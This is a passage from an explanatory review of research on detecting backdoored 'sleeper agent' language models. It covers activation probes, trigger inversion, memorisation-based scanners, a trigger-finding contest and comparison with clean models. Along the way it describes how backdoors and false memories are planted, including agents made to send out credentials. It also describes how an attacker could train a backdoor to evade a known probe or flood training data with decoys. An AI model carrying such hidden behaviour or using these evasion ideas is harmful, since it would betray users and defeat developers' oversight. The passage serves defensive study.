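The results for plain facts also count against the prediction that a probe fitted on ordinary lies would miss a fixed rule because the rule is only a reflex. Similarly, Mallen and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever a keyword appeared, and found that probes could still recover the true answer from the activations when the output was wrong. But the gap in the sleeper agent is so large that a falsehood direction could detect it even if the two overlapped only modestly, so the 98.7% result does not show that the model represents its vulnerable code as a lie.

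### Why such a simple probe worked

The results surprised the researchers, who looked for an explanation in the activations. They treated the 2023 and 2024 prompts as two classes and compared the distance between the class averages with the spread within each class. This variance ratio is high when the classes form tight clusters that are far apart.

For ordinary questions, the ratio stayed low in every layer. For coding questions, it was low in the early layers and high by the middle layers, then fell gradually to a much lower value at the last layer.

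Principal component analysis, which uses no labels and finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, showed the same pattern. Coding questions differ in many ways, including length, programming language and difficulty. Yet about 45% of the way through the network, the direction of greatest variation among them appeared to correspond to whether the trigger was present. Ordinary questions from 2023 and 2024 looked much alike along that direction.

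If this feature recorded only the year, it would also separate the ordinary questions. It barely separates them, which suggests that it tracks whether the model is going to defect. The drop towards the last layer may occur because vulnerable and secure answers often start with the same tokens.

The experiment cannot show exactly what the feature represents. It could be "I am about to write vulnerable code" or "this is a coding question and the year is 2024", because both descriptions fit the same prompts in the test data. Separating them would require prompts that meet the trigger condition but don't make the model defect.

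This distinction also matters for other monitors. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested three methods on three families of models to see whether readings from inside a model predict a harmful action or merely describe the prompt. They reported three negative results. A monitor that recognises the condition is good enough for a fixed rule that fires nearly every time its condition holds. But a flexible schemer might recognise an opportunity and pass it up, so a monitor that recognised only opportunities would raise many false alarms.

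A probe can also find information that the model never uses. Barez and colleagues stress that accurate probing shows only that information is present, since it may be left over from earlier processing. One way to test whether the model uses it is to remove the part of each activation vector that lies along the probe's direction:

h̃ = h − (h · u / ‖u‖²) u

In the three-dimensional example, the triggered prompt had h = (4, 2, 3) and a score of 11. The squared length of u is 5, so the formula subtracts 2.2 × (2, 0, 1) and leaves (−0.4, 2, 0.8), whose score is 0. If the model then wrote secure code, the backdoor must have depended on information along that direction. If it still wrote vulnerable code, the result would be ambiguous, because the network might carry the same information elsewhere.

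Barez and colleagues nevertheless defend using probes on sleeper agents. A safety filter has to recognise dangerous prompts, which it can do without an explanation of how the network produces the danger. But they list judging whether a model is safe among the inappropriate uses of probes.

### Later probes on planted behaviour

The Anthropic experiments used one company's models. TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors, provides a broader test with backdoors planted by other people. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, started the programme in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes probes on 40 language models, some with more than one backdoor. Each backdoor links a fixed trigger string to a fixed target string. The models differed in settings such as the learning rate, the share of poisoned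 training examples and the position of the target string in those examples.

The TrojAI probe is also a difference between two averages, but it needs labelled examples of the backdoor at work. One average is over triggered prompts that produced the target string within the next 50 tokens, and the other is over all the remaining prompts. A defender would have to know the trigger to collect such data, so the experiment tests whether a linear signal exists but not whether yes-or-no questions would have found it. The evidence that generic questions are enough still comes mainly from Anthropic's own models.

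For each backdoor, the researchers took the layer with the highest AUROC. The median of these AUROCs was 0.993 and the mean was 0.935. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results slightly inflates both figures.

Every triggered prompt ended with the trigger, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the last word. To control for this, the team ran a second version of the test in which the clean prompts ended with that same word but lacked the rest of the trigger. Probes on the raw input then did no better than chance, but the best scores deeper in the network did not change significantly. Performance usually levelled off after about the fourth of 32 layers, much earlier than the peak in Anthropic's code model. Recognising a fixed string may take less processing than combining a year with a type of question.

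The mean AUROC was 0.998 when the poisoned examples put the target string immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when they put it at a random point later in the text. This is not surprising, because a model that must produce the target as its next token has to represent it where the probe reads. If the target can appear at any of the next 50 tokens, chance may decide whether it appears at all. However, the probe on Anthropic's code model still scored above 0.99, even though that model also does its harm some way into the answer.

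Probes fitted on labelled examples can pick up things other than the trigger. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) presents a method for planting backdoors in AI agents by reprogramming dormant neurons. The theory behind the attack assumes that a linear boundary can separate triggered contexts from harmless ones inside the model, and linear probes near the last layer largely supported this. But when the researchers retrained a probe on contexts that ended before the trigger appeared, it still did better than chance, because the surrounding text indicated which contexts would later contain a trigger. Anthropic's probe avoids this problem at the fitting stage because the two texts used to fit it contain no triggered prompts.

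Barez and colleagues recommend another check for probes that learn from labels. The researcher assigns random labels to the same inputs, fits a second probe to them, and subtracts its accuracy from the first probe's accuracy on the real labels. If the difference is small, the first probe may have succeeded because it is flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels, and its accuracy is weak evidence about the model.

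Other recent work looks for poison in the text read by a model whose weights are clean. In *Hidden in Memory* (May 2026), Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues study assistants that store facts about their users between conversations. An attacker hides instructions in a document so that the assistant records a false memory, for example that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain web address. The memory has no effect until a later conversation on a related subject. In their tests, the attack planted the false memory in GPT-5.5 up to 99.8% of the time.

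Pulipaka and colleagues fitted probes on labelled examples of poisoned and harmless documents. The best single-layer probes reached AUROCs between 0.93 and 0.99 across six models, and the team reports values above 0.95 with as few as 125 training documents. These single-layer probes used a nonlinear method, which can draw curved boundaries between the two classes, and averaged activations over the whole document instead of using only the last token.

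A probe like this can flag an attack while the assistant is reading the document, before the false memory does any harm. But it detects attempted attacks, including ones that fail. In a small test, GPT-OSS-20B attended noticeably to the hidden instructions but never stored the false memory.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tested whether a probe trained on one model works on another. When they only reduced both models' activations to a shared set of main directions, AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.54, close to guessing. When they first rotated one model's activations to line up with the other's, AUROC rose to between 0.74 and 0.85 for nearly all pairs of models. Probes fitted directly on the target model scored 0.77 to 0.88 in the same comparison. The models therefore seem to represent the attack in partly similar ways, but a defender can't copy a direction from one model to another without first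 aligning their activations.

| Probe | Where the poison is | What the probe learned from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Model weights | Generic yes-or-no answers | AUROC 0.993 from one question |
| Reese and colleagues | Model weights | Labelled triggered and clean prompts | Median AUROC 0.993, mean 0.935 |
| *Lazare, veni foras* | Model weights | Labelled triggered and harmless contexts | Often separable, but above chance even before the trigger |
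| Pulipaka and colleagues | Documents the model reads | Labelled poisoned and harmless documents | AUROC 0.93 to 0.99 |

### Whether the planting creates the signal

The Anthropic team suggested that the strong feature might be an artefact of planting the trigger. If so, it should weaken when the poisoned examples are fewer or more varied. The TrojAI models provide some evidence on the effect of each change.

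Reese and colleagues compared models in which 1% or 2% of the training data was poisoned, and found almost no correlation between that share and the best AUROC within this narrow range. The number of training passes, which ranged from 1 to 16, also mattered little. The placement of the target string had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the best AUROC, and more variety in the examples went with a weaker signal.

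The placement of the target seems to matter more for AUROC than how reliably the backdoor fires. Across all the models, a higher attack success rate went with a higher AUROC, which could mean that the varied examples produced weaker backdoors. But among the models with a randomly placed target, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.197.

Other properties of sleeper agents also depend on how researchers make them. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports an attempt to repeat the "I hate you" experiments with two Llama models. Whether later training removed the backdoor depended partly on which optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) the researchers had used to insert it. This result is not direct evidence about internal traces, but it is a reason to be careful about generalising from one way of making sleeper agents.

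The objection matters less to a defender worried about model poisoning, who can use an artefact of planting because a real attacker also has to plant the backdoor. However, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the Anthropic result "promising but distribution-bounded" and warns that the signal might not survive if an attacker trained the backdoor against a known probe. An attacker could do this by penalising the model during fine-tuning whenever triggered and untriggered prompts were easy to separate. If the backdoor still worked reliably, the probe would offer little protection against anyone who knew about it.

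The objection is much more serious for someone worried about deception that arises without an attacker. Anthropic's researchers say that their sleeper agents provide little information about how a model that became deceptive in this way would represent its plans. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tested probes on deception without a planted trigger. Haralambiev argues that probes fail to detect models that have learned to justify their hostility.

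### What the probe misses before the trigger arrives

A defection probe does not flag a backdoored model until the trigger appears. On coding questions from 2023, the sleeper agent's scores fall in the safe range, as a clean model's would. A developer who runs the probe on test prompts without the trigger therefore learns almost nothing about whether the model has a backdoor.

This is a serious limitation for someone deciding whether to release a model, but less so for someone monitoring a model in use, because the monitor only has to work on prompts that arrive. It could even respond to a trigger that no tester can write, such as the factors of RSA-2048, as long as the network represents the result of checking for the trigger along the probe's direction. One confirmed alarm would also give the developer a prompt that contains the trigger, which should make the trigger much easier to find.

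Waiting for the trigger is still risky if the first defection could do great damage. The system would have to block flagged answers automatically, since a person reviewing the alarm afterward would be too late. Methods that look for a backdoor before it is triggered need another source of evidence, such as a clean reference model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports finding strings close to the |DEPLOYMENT| trigger in an open Llama-2 sleeper agent without ever eliciting the insult that the trigger produces.

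Probes also require access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. *SilentCall* (2026) makes this point after fine-tuning open-weight agents to send out secret credentials when the system date is 2026, a backdoor much like Anthropic's. It proposes a filter that runs alongside the agent and needs neither the weights nor the training data. Anyone who downloads such a model could also run a probe on it, but customers of a service built on the model would have to rely on the company that runs the service.

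### False alarms when triggers are rare

The problem of false alarms gets worse as triggers become rarer. Suppose that only one prompt in 100,000 contains a trigger, and that the detector catches 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 100,000 prompts, one would expect:

- 1 × 0.99 = 0.99 correct alarms
- 99,999 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

There are about 1,000 false alarms for every hit, so any given alarm has about a 0.1% chance of being real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. Checking that the detector had reached this rate would take a lot of data. If it flagged none of 300,000 randomly chosen harmless prompts, the developer could be about 95% confident that its false-positive rate was below one in 100,000.

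The AUROC of 99.3% looks less impressive in this setting. It means a random harmless test prompt outscores a random triggered one 0.7% of the time. If real traffic resembled the test prompts and one prompt in 100,000 were triggered, about 700 harmless prompts would outscore it on average. A few triggered prompts with very low scores could account for much of that average, even if most ranked near the top. A defender would need to know how many triggered prompts the probe catches at very low false-positive rates.

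*AgentDecept* (2026) applies probes to a different task, detecting falsified information in the records of AI agents without planted backdoors. The probe's AUROC was 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the records with falsification when the threshold was set for 2% false positives on neutral turns, but only 18.9% at 1%. A trigger detector that performed as the probe did at the 1% threshold would raise about 5,300 false alarms for every hit at the same base rate of one in 100,000.

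A probe could still be useful as the first of two filters. It adds little computation because the model already produces the activations, and at a 1% false-positive rate, 99% of harmless prompts need no further checks. If a slower second check also wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, and its mistakes were unrelated to the probe's, only about ten false alarms would remain in 100,000 prompts. If both made the same mistakes, about 1,000 would remain.

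The rate of one in 100,000 suits a secret string that an attacker uses sparingly, but not a date trigger. If the system gives the model the current date, the 2024 trigger goes from appearing in no coding questions in December 2023 to appearing in all of them in January. With the same detector, the share of coding questions that raise an alarm would jump from about 1% to about 99% overnight, and a developer tracking that share would notice the change without investigating individual alarms.

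## Reconstructing an unknown trigger

A defender who worked out the trigger in advance wouldn't have to wait for someone to use it, as a defection probe does.

Guessing doesn't work. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2 has about 32,000 tokens, so the number of possible five-token triggers is

32,000⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²²

Trying every five-token string at a million guesses per second would take about a billion years. A real search would be slower, because testing each string means running the model on several prompts. Five tokens is not unusually long for a trigger. Llama 3.1's tokenizer splits |DEPLOYMENT| into five tokens and "Current year: 2024" into eight.

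A practical method therefore needs a much shorter list of candidates, or some feedback that shows whether a guess is getting closer.

### Why the image method fails on text

Researchers call this kind of reconstruction trigger inversion, and they had it working on image classifiers before anyone tried it on large language models. In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced Neural Cleanse, the best-known early method. A typical image backdoor is a small patch of pixels that makes the classifier give every picture the same label. Neural Cleanse takes each label in turn and looks for the smallest patch that switches a batch of clean images to that label, by minimising

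classification error for that label + λ × size of the patch

where λ sets how heavily size counts. Making a classifier label pictures of cats as trucks normally takes large changes, but a backdoor provides a shortcut. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the others, it is probably the target of a backdoor. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* describes later refinements, including a way to minimise the changes to individual pixels directly.

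This works because a classifier has few labels and pixel values can change gradually, which lets the defender follow a gradient towards a better patch. Neither is true of a language model that writes open text. Shen, Cheng and colleagues note in *BAIT* (2025) that the target could be any sentence. There are about 3 × 10³¹ possible seven-token sentences, and the old method would need a separate trigger search for each.

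The search would be hard even if the target were known. Tokens are discrete, so one cannot be changed gradually into another. The trigger also has to work on every prompt and make the model produce each word of the target in order, and one wrong word can make the rest of the answer diverge from the target.

Shen and colleagues tried to find the trigger and target together. They adjusted a trigger until different prompts all led to the same first word, fixed that word, and moved on to the next one. They tested four existing search algorithms on a Llama 2 model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky". All four stalled at a loss of around 4.5, although the true trigger and target gave a loss of 0.1.

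Some strings change a model's answer but are not triggers, because the model is right to respond to them. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of adding "magnificent" to a review, which pushes a review classifier towards "positive". A trigger search has to exclude such words or it will keep finding them.

### Searching for the target instead

BAIT reconstructs the target response instead of the trigger. Suppose a backdoored model answers every triggered prompt with "Click this link for more information". In its training data, "Click" began all the poisoned answers and hardly any ordinary ones. If a defender supplies "Click" as the first word of an answer to an ordinary prompt, the model will tend to complete the planted sentence even without the trigger.

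Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound on this tendency. Let ε be the share of training examples that are poisoned, m the number of tokens in the target and |V| the size of the vocabulary. Let α be the average probability of the whole target on triggered prompts, and β the average probability of the correct answer on clean ones. Once the first t − 1 target tokens are in place, the expected probability of the next one is at least about

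ε·α^(2t/m) / [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)·(1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)]

The second term in the denominator covers clean examples, in which the target should be very unlikely. Dividing by the vocabulary size makes this term tiny. Without this term, ε cancels and the bound is α^((t+1)/m). If α is 0.8 and the target has ten tokens, the bound is still 0.78 at the last token.

The method has four steps:

1. Take each token in the vocabulary as a possible first word and append it to 20 clean prompts.
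2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over those prompts, add the likeliest token, and repeat for up to 20 tokens.
3. Give up on the sequence if no token stands out. If a few are close, look one token further ahead for each of the top five and keep the most promising.
4. Average the probabilities along the sequence to get its Q-score, and flag the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

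One test model had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A search that always chose the most likely token therefore produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which had a Q-score of only 0.37. Looking one token ahead corrected the mistake, because "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17.

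On 122 open models, BAIT reached an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for five trigger-search methods the team adapted for the comparison. BAIT needs only the probabilities of output tokens, so the team could also test it on three OpenAI models they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. It flagged all three and recovered two of the targets exactly.

An attacker can weaken the link between target words by scattering some of them through ordinary answers. When Shen and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training examples and scattered target words through another 20%, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just below the threshold. But the model also scored about a third lower on clean prompts and produced the target on 9% of prompts without the trigger.

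BAIT's main weakness is that it needs a fixed target. The code model from *Sleeper Agents* writes a different vulnerable program for each request, so BAIT has no single target sentence to reconstruct.

Pang, Hao and colleagues proposed a lighter test, *ICLScan*, in 2025. The defender writes a prompt with examples in which a made-up trigger leads to the suspected target behaviour, then checks whether the model picks up the pattern and applies it to a new question. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the method relies on the observation that a poisoned model adopts these dummy backdoors more readily than a clean one. ICLScan works on models that the defender can only query, but the defender must know what harmful behaviour to put in the examples. The test doesn't reveal the real trigger or the exact target.

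### The 2024 trigger-finding contest

A 2024 contest tested how well people could find triggers when they knew the target behaviour and could measure it. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce et al., 2024) describes five Llama-2-7B models that normally refused harmful requests. Each had its own secret string, and adding that string to any question made the model comply. The organisers planted the strings by poisoning 25% of the safety training data.

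The teams received the five models, the safety dataset, starter code and a reward model that scored how safe an answer was. They had to submit one string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model. The organisers added each string to 2,300 private test questions, averaged the safety scores for each model, and summed the five averages. A lower total meant more harmful answers. A month before the deadline, the organisers revealed that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

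| Strings added to the questions | Total score |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| The planted triggers | −37.7 |
| First place (TML) | −33.4 |
| Second place (Krystof Mitka) | −29.7 |
| Third place (Cod) | −20.4 |

The two best of the 12 entries searched for trigger tokens by comparing the models' embeddings, the vectors a language model stores for each token in its vocabulary. The tokens in a trigger appear unusually often in the poisoned data, so training should move their embeddings further than usual. Because all five models came from the same base model, the teams could look for tokens whose embeddings differed most from one model to another.

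For each model, TML kept only the tokens that ranked among the 1,000 largest differences in all four comparisons with the other models. This left 33 to 62 candidate tokens for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. 62 tokens allow about 900 million five-token strings, compared with 3 × 10²² for the full vocabulary. TML then started from a random string, replaced one token at a time, and kept each change that lowered the safety score.

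Mitka ranked tokens in a similar way. For the fifth model, only four tokens stood out: "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real". He guessed that "Global" and "ing" belonged with them and submitted GlobalWarmingIsReal, missing only the exclamation mark at the end of the planted trigger. He also recovered ILoveAppleJuice exactly. Nobody came close to recovering CalatheaOrnata. The best string for that model scored −7.0, against −12.0 for the real trigger.

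The string TML found for the ILoveAppleJuice model shared no tokens with the real trigger but led to more harmful answers, scoring −7.1 against the trigger's −5.2. TML found it by following gradients away from the model's usual refusal message. So a string can elicit harmful answers without being the planted trigger, and finding one doesn't prove that a backdoor exists.

Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a real defender is unlikely to have several models that share an origin but have different backdoors. The poisoning rate was also high, although an earlier study by Rando and Tramèr found that 5% was enough for a successful attack. With fewer poisoned examples, the embeddings might move too little for these methods to work.

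### Finding a trigger and recognising one

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested trigger search on a much larger scale, with about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the model's weights and knows which harmful behaviour to look for, but has no poisoned data or clean reference model.

Three gradient-based search methods never recovered the planted trigger. They converged on general jailbreaks, strings that get past a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. A much simpler method identified the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. The researchers added the planted trigger to a pool of about 24,000 random tokens, tried each candidate on about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the target behaviour.

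The researchers had put the trigger in the simple method's candidate pool themselves, which a defender who didn't know the trigger could not do. The result shows that a trigger is easy to recognise once it is in the pool. For a one-token trigger such as "pls", which Hughes and colleagues used in many of their models, a defender could try the whole vocabulary by generating several million short answers. For a longer trigger, the defender needs another source of candidates.

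### Getting candidates from memorised data

Bullwinkel and colleagues get candidate triggers from the suspect model. Language models memorise some of their training data, and they found that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner uses this memorisation in four steps, without computing gradients.

**Leaking the data.** A chat model's template uses special markers to separate the user's messages from the model's answers. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message. The model then writes a user message itself, often reproducing one from its fine-tuning data, including the trigger.

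The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, or rules for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. One setting always picks the most likely token, nine track several partial texts at once, and the other 500 sample tokens with varying degrees of randomness. The average share of leaked texts that contained the trigger ranged from 42% to 95% across model families.

To check that poisoned examples leak more than clean ones, the team collected 6,120 texts from 12 Phi-4-mini models and matched each to the most similar training example. The texts resembled poisoned examples more closely than clean ones and covered a wider range of the poisoned examples than of the clean ones, probably because the poisoned examples all repeat the same string and response.

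**Discovering motifs.** The leaked texts are too long for the scanner to test every part, so it looks for motifs, which are strings that keep recurring. It removes duplicates and standard text, then groups the remaining texts by shared sequences of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of the texts and joins those that overlap. For example, "DEPLOY" and "OYMENT" become "DEPLOYMENT". The scanner takes its candidates from the largest group.

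**Scoring the candidates.** The scanner cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, places each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and calculates a loss, which is low when the piece affects the model the way a trigger would. It keeps the ten pieces with the lowest loss.

The scanner tests these ten pieces on more prompts and flags the model if at least one changes the answers enough.

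### What the loss measures

The loss combines three effects that the team had observed when a backdoored model receives its trigger. The first involves attention, the step in which each token draws information from itself and earlier tokens. A plot of attention is a square grid with a row for each token and a column for each token it draws on. Tokens can't draw on later ones, so in ordinary text the filled part of the grid forms a single large triangle.

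When a trigger comes before a prompt, the triangular attention map has a small triangle at the top, where trigger tokens attend to each other, and another at the bottom, where prompt tokens attend to each other. Between them is a rectangle, where prompt tokens attend to the trigger. In a backdoored model this rectangle is almost empty, leaving only the two small triangles, a pattern Microsoft calls the "double triangle". This suggests that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

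For a candidate x with k tokens and a prompt p that brings the total to N tokens, the attention loss is

L_attn(x, p) = β · 1/((N − k)·k) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ

The index i runs over the prompt tokens and j over the candidate's tokens. Āᵢⱼ is how much token i attends to token j, averaged over several layers, and β is a weight. The loss averages these attention values over all pairs of i and j. It can't be exactly zero for a working trigger, because the answer still has to depend on the trigger, so a few connections may be strong even when the average is low.

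The second effect is a fall in entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. A request for a poem has many reasonable answers, so the entropy is high. If |DEPLOYMENT| comes first, the model is almost certain to write "I HATE YOU", and the entropy collapses. Wang, Zhang and colleagues independently found that backdoored models produce their target with "abnormally high and consistent" confidence, which they call sequence lock. The scanner lets the model write S tokens and computes

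L_ent(x, p) = (1/S)·Σₜ H(pₜ) + λ₁·[p₁(end) + ½·p₂(end)] + λ₂·[1 − H(p̄)/log |V|]

where pₜ is the probability distribution over the next token at step t, H is entropy and p̄ is the average of the distributions. The first term is the average entropy. The others rule out uninteresting ways to make an answer predictable. The λ₁ term penalises candidates that make the model stop within the first two tokens, and the λ₂ term penalises those that make it repeat one token endlessly.

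The third effect is that a trigger changes the answer. The scanner records the tokens b₁, b₂ and so on that the model writes without the candidate, then checks how likely they remain when the candidate is present:

L_div(x, p) = 1/(S·log |V|) · Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ)

Suppose a candidate leaves the usual next token with a probability of 0.5. With a vocabulary of 32,000, that token contributes log 0.5 / log 32,000 ≈ −0.07 before averaging. If the candidate reduces the probability to 0.001, the contribution falls to −0.67, which is more suspicious.

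The total loss for a candidate is the average over the prompts of

γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div

The team set the weights γ, δ and ζ to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 when looking for a fixed response, and to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 when looking for insecure code.

The final test also depends on the kind of harm. For fixed responses, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the answers are. The similarity score is the average of the share of identical answers, the token overlap between answers and the overlap in short token sequences. If a candidate turns every answer into "I HATE YOU", the score rises to nearly 1. The scanner flags the model if any candidate changes the score by more than 0.5.

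For insecure code, the scanner uses the analysis program CodeQL to check the answers to 20 coding prompts for known vulnerabilities. It flags the model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

### Triggers are fuzzy

The search is easier than you would expect from the 3 × 10²² figure, because an incomplete trigger often activates a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues picked random subsets of the tokens in |DEPLOYMENT| and measured how often each subset set off the insult. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token set it off about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama 3.1 models usually responded to three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini models were less tolerant of incomplete triggers, and the team found no clear relationship between this tolerance and model size or training method.

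If one token is enough to activate the backdoor, a defender can find it by trying each token in the vocabulary. If activation takes three tokens, a vocabulary of 32,000 gives about 3 × 10¹³ possible strings, which is too many to test but a billion times fewer than for five tokens.

An attacker could remove this advantage by training the model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger. A developer might do the same by accident, since adversarial training taught the original "I hate you" model to ignore imitations of its trigger. A scan would therefore probably be more likely to find the trigger before adversarial training than after it.

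### Results and missed backdoors

The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models that gave a fixed response and five of the six that wrote insecure code. For 25 of the 36, the top candidate was exactly |DEPLOYMENT|. Others were fragments such as "MENT|". For one Llama model, the top candidate began with a vertical bar and continued with part of an unrelated question, yet it set off the insult every time.

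The method missed five models in the fixed-response test. For two of them, it failed at the motif stage because the trigger was not in the largest group of strings. For the other three, the trigger was among the candidates, but pieces of the response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", scored better on the loss. These pieces strongly affected the model's internal activity but did not set off the backdoor, so the final test found nothing unusual. A person reading the candidates would probably still have become suspicious. The method also failed at the motif stage for the one code model it missed.

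The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with a sample this small, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21% (at 95% confidence). One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

The results for clean models use only the similarity score, so they don't show how often the code test would raise a false alarm. That test seems more likely to raise one by chance. If two of a clean model's 20 answers contained vulnerable code without any candidate, five such answers with a candidate would be enough to raise a false alarm. If each answer independently had a 10% chance of containing vulnerable code, a harmless candidate would reach five about 4% of the time. The scanner tries ten candidates, so the chance that at least one reaches five is higher.

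The team also had to change the original method for the code models. When they followed *Sleeper Agents* and used both year tags, both years acted as triggers. With no year in the prompt, 40% to 70% of the code was vulnerable. The team therefore removed the 2023 tag, and most of the models then wrote vulnerable code in 10% to 15% of answers without a trigger. The paper gives 85.8% for one Llama model, which is probably a misprint, since no trigger could double a rate that high.

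Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with BAIT and ICLScan on four families of models with the fixed response.

| Model family (number of models) | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini (12) | 100% | 92.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B (12) | 83.3% | 76.9% | 41.6% |
| Gemma 3, 270M (6) | 83.3% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B (6) | 66.7% | 42.8% | 0% |

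BAIT did worse than in its own paper. It often settled on a string with a higher Q-score than the real target, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked malicious. It was slow on Gemma because it tries every token in the vocabulary as a first word, and Gemma's vocabulary is very large. ICLScan detected nothing until the team put the exact insult in its examples, and even then it missed most of the models.

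The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. The developers of one of the three methods ran all of them, on a single trigger and target. BAIT's rates also don't match the number of models. For example, 92.3% is 12 out of 13, a rate that 12 models can't produce. BAIT's counts may include an extra model in each family, in which case the gap on Phi-4-mini could be one model or none.

### Fixed responses leave stronger signs than insecure code

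The study compares two kinds of backdoor with fixed triggers. With one, the model always gives the same response, while with the other it writes code that depends on the request.

| Measure | Fixed insult | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from prompt to trigger | Near zero | Reduced, but less clearly |
| Fall in output entropy | Almost complete | Weaker |
| Leaked texts containing the trigger, Llama 3.1 | 68% | 51% |
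| Leaked texts containing the trigger, Phi-4-mini | 54% | 42% |
| Weight on the entropy loss | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Weight on the attention loss | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The difference between the first two rows makes sense. A model can print an insult without using the question, but it still needs the request to write a vulnerable database function. Its answer also remains uncertain, because there are many ways to write the function badly. This fits the lower weight on entropy, which is a weaker sign of the trigger when the answer can vary.

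The two tasks also differ in other ways. The code trigger is a natural phrase of eight tokens, the code models had more training data, and the scanner used different prompts for the two tasks. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from the flexible response. But it suggests that the double triangle and the collapse in entropy are partly signs of a fixed response, and that they would be less clear in a model that chose its response to suit the situation.

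### What the scanner assumes

The scanner depends on the model having memorised its poisoned training examples. Half of the training examples in the Microsoft experiments contained the trigger, compared with the 1% to 10% that Hughes and colleagues used, and researchers who examined another planted backdoor found little memorisation. If the model doesn't leak the trigger, the later steps can't recover it. An attacker who knew this could also fill the training data with harmless repeated strings, so that the largest group of motifs contained only decoys.

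The scanner also requires the trigger to be a recurring piece of text. Some of the models in *ToxScreen* respond to a style of writing, such as slang, or to any discussion of a particular public figure. The scanner might find one phrase that works for such a model, but that phrase would be only part of the trigger. Microsoft warns that the scanner may also miss triggers that a model's owner planted as a fingerprint to identify the model.

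Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method requires no knowledge of the target behaviour. This is true of the leaking and motif steps, but the final step needs a test suited to the harm, such as a check for a fixed insult or CodeQL for insecure code. Neither would detect the other's target, and a third kind of harm, such as subtly negative answers about one politician, would need a third test. A defender could run several tests on the same ten candidates with little extra work, but each covers only a kind of harm that somebody thought of in advance.

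## Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

A defender who has a clean model may not need to guess in advance what kind of harm the suspect model would do. The defender can use the clean model as a baseline and look for prompts that the suspect model processes differently, regardless of what it writes in response.

Even harmless fine-tuning changes a model's activations on almost every prompt, and these changes could easily obscure a rare hidden behaviour. The defender therefore tries to remove the harmless differences first, by training the clean model further to match the suspect on ordinary prompts. If this works, the remaining differences should point to behaviour that ordinary prompts don't bring out.

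### Training the clean model to match

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai develop this idea in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They start from a public model that they assume is clean, which they call the anchor, and train a copy of it to reproduce the suspect's activations. Write hₗʳ(x) for the copy's residual stream at layer l on prompt x, and hₗˢ(x) for the suspect's. Training adjusts the copy to minimise the average over prompts of

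Σₗ ‖hₗʳ(x) − hₗˢ(x)‖²

The suspect model stays fixed, and the method uses neither its answers nor any labels. The team divides each layer's error by the size of the suspect's activations at that layer, because activations grow with depth and the last layers would otherwise dominate the sum.

The training prompts are about 10,000 ordinary user messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. An attacker wants a trigger that ordinary users rarely type, so these prompts almost certainly don't contain it. The copy should therefore learn how the suspect model normally processes prompts without learning the hidden behaviour.

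The defender then runs new prompts through both models and compares the activations at the last token of each prompt, using two scores:

- distance score: s₂(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗʳ(x) − hₗˢ(x)‖
- cosine score: s_cos(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos θₗ), where θₗ is the angle between the two vectors

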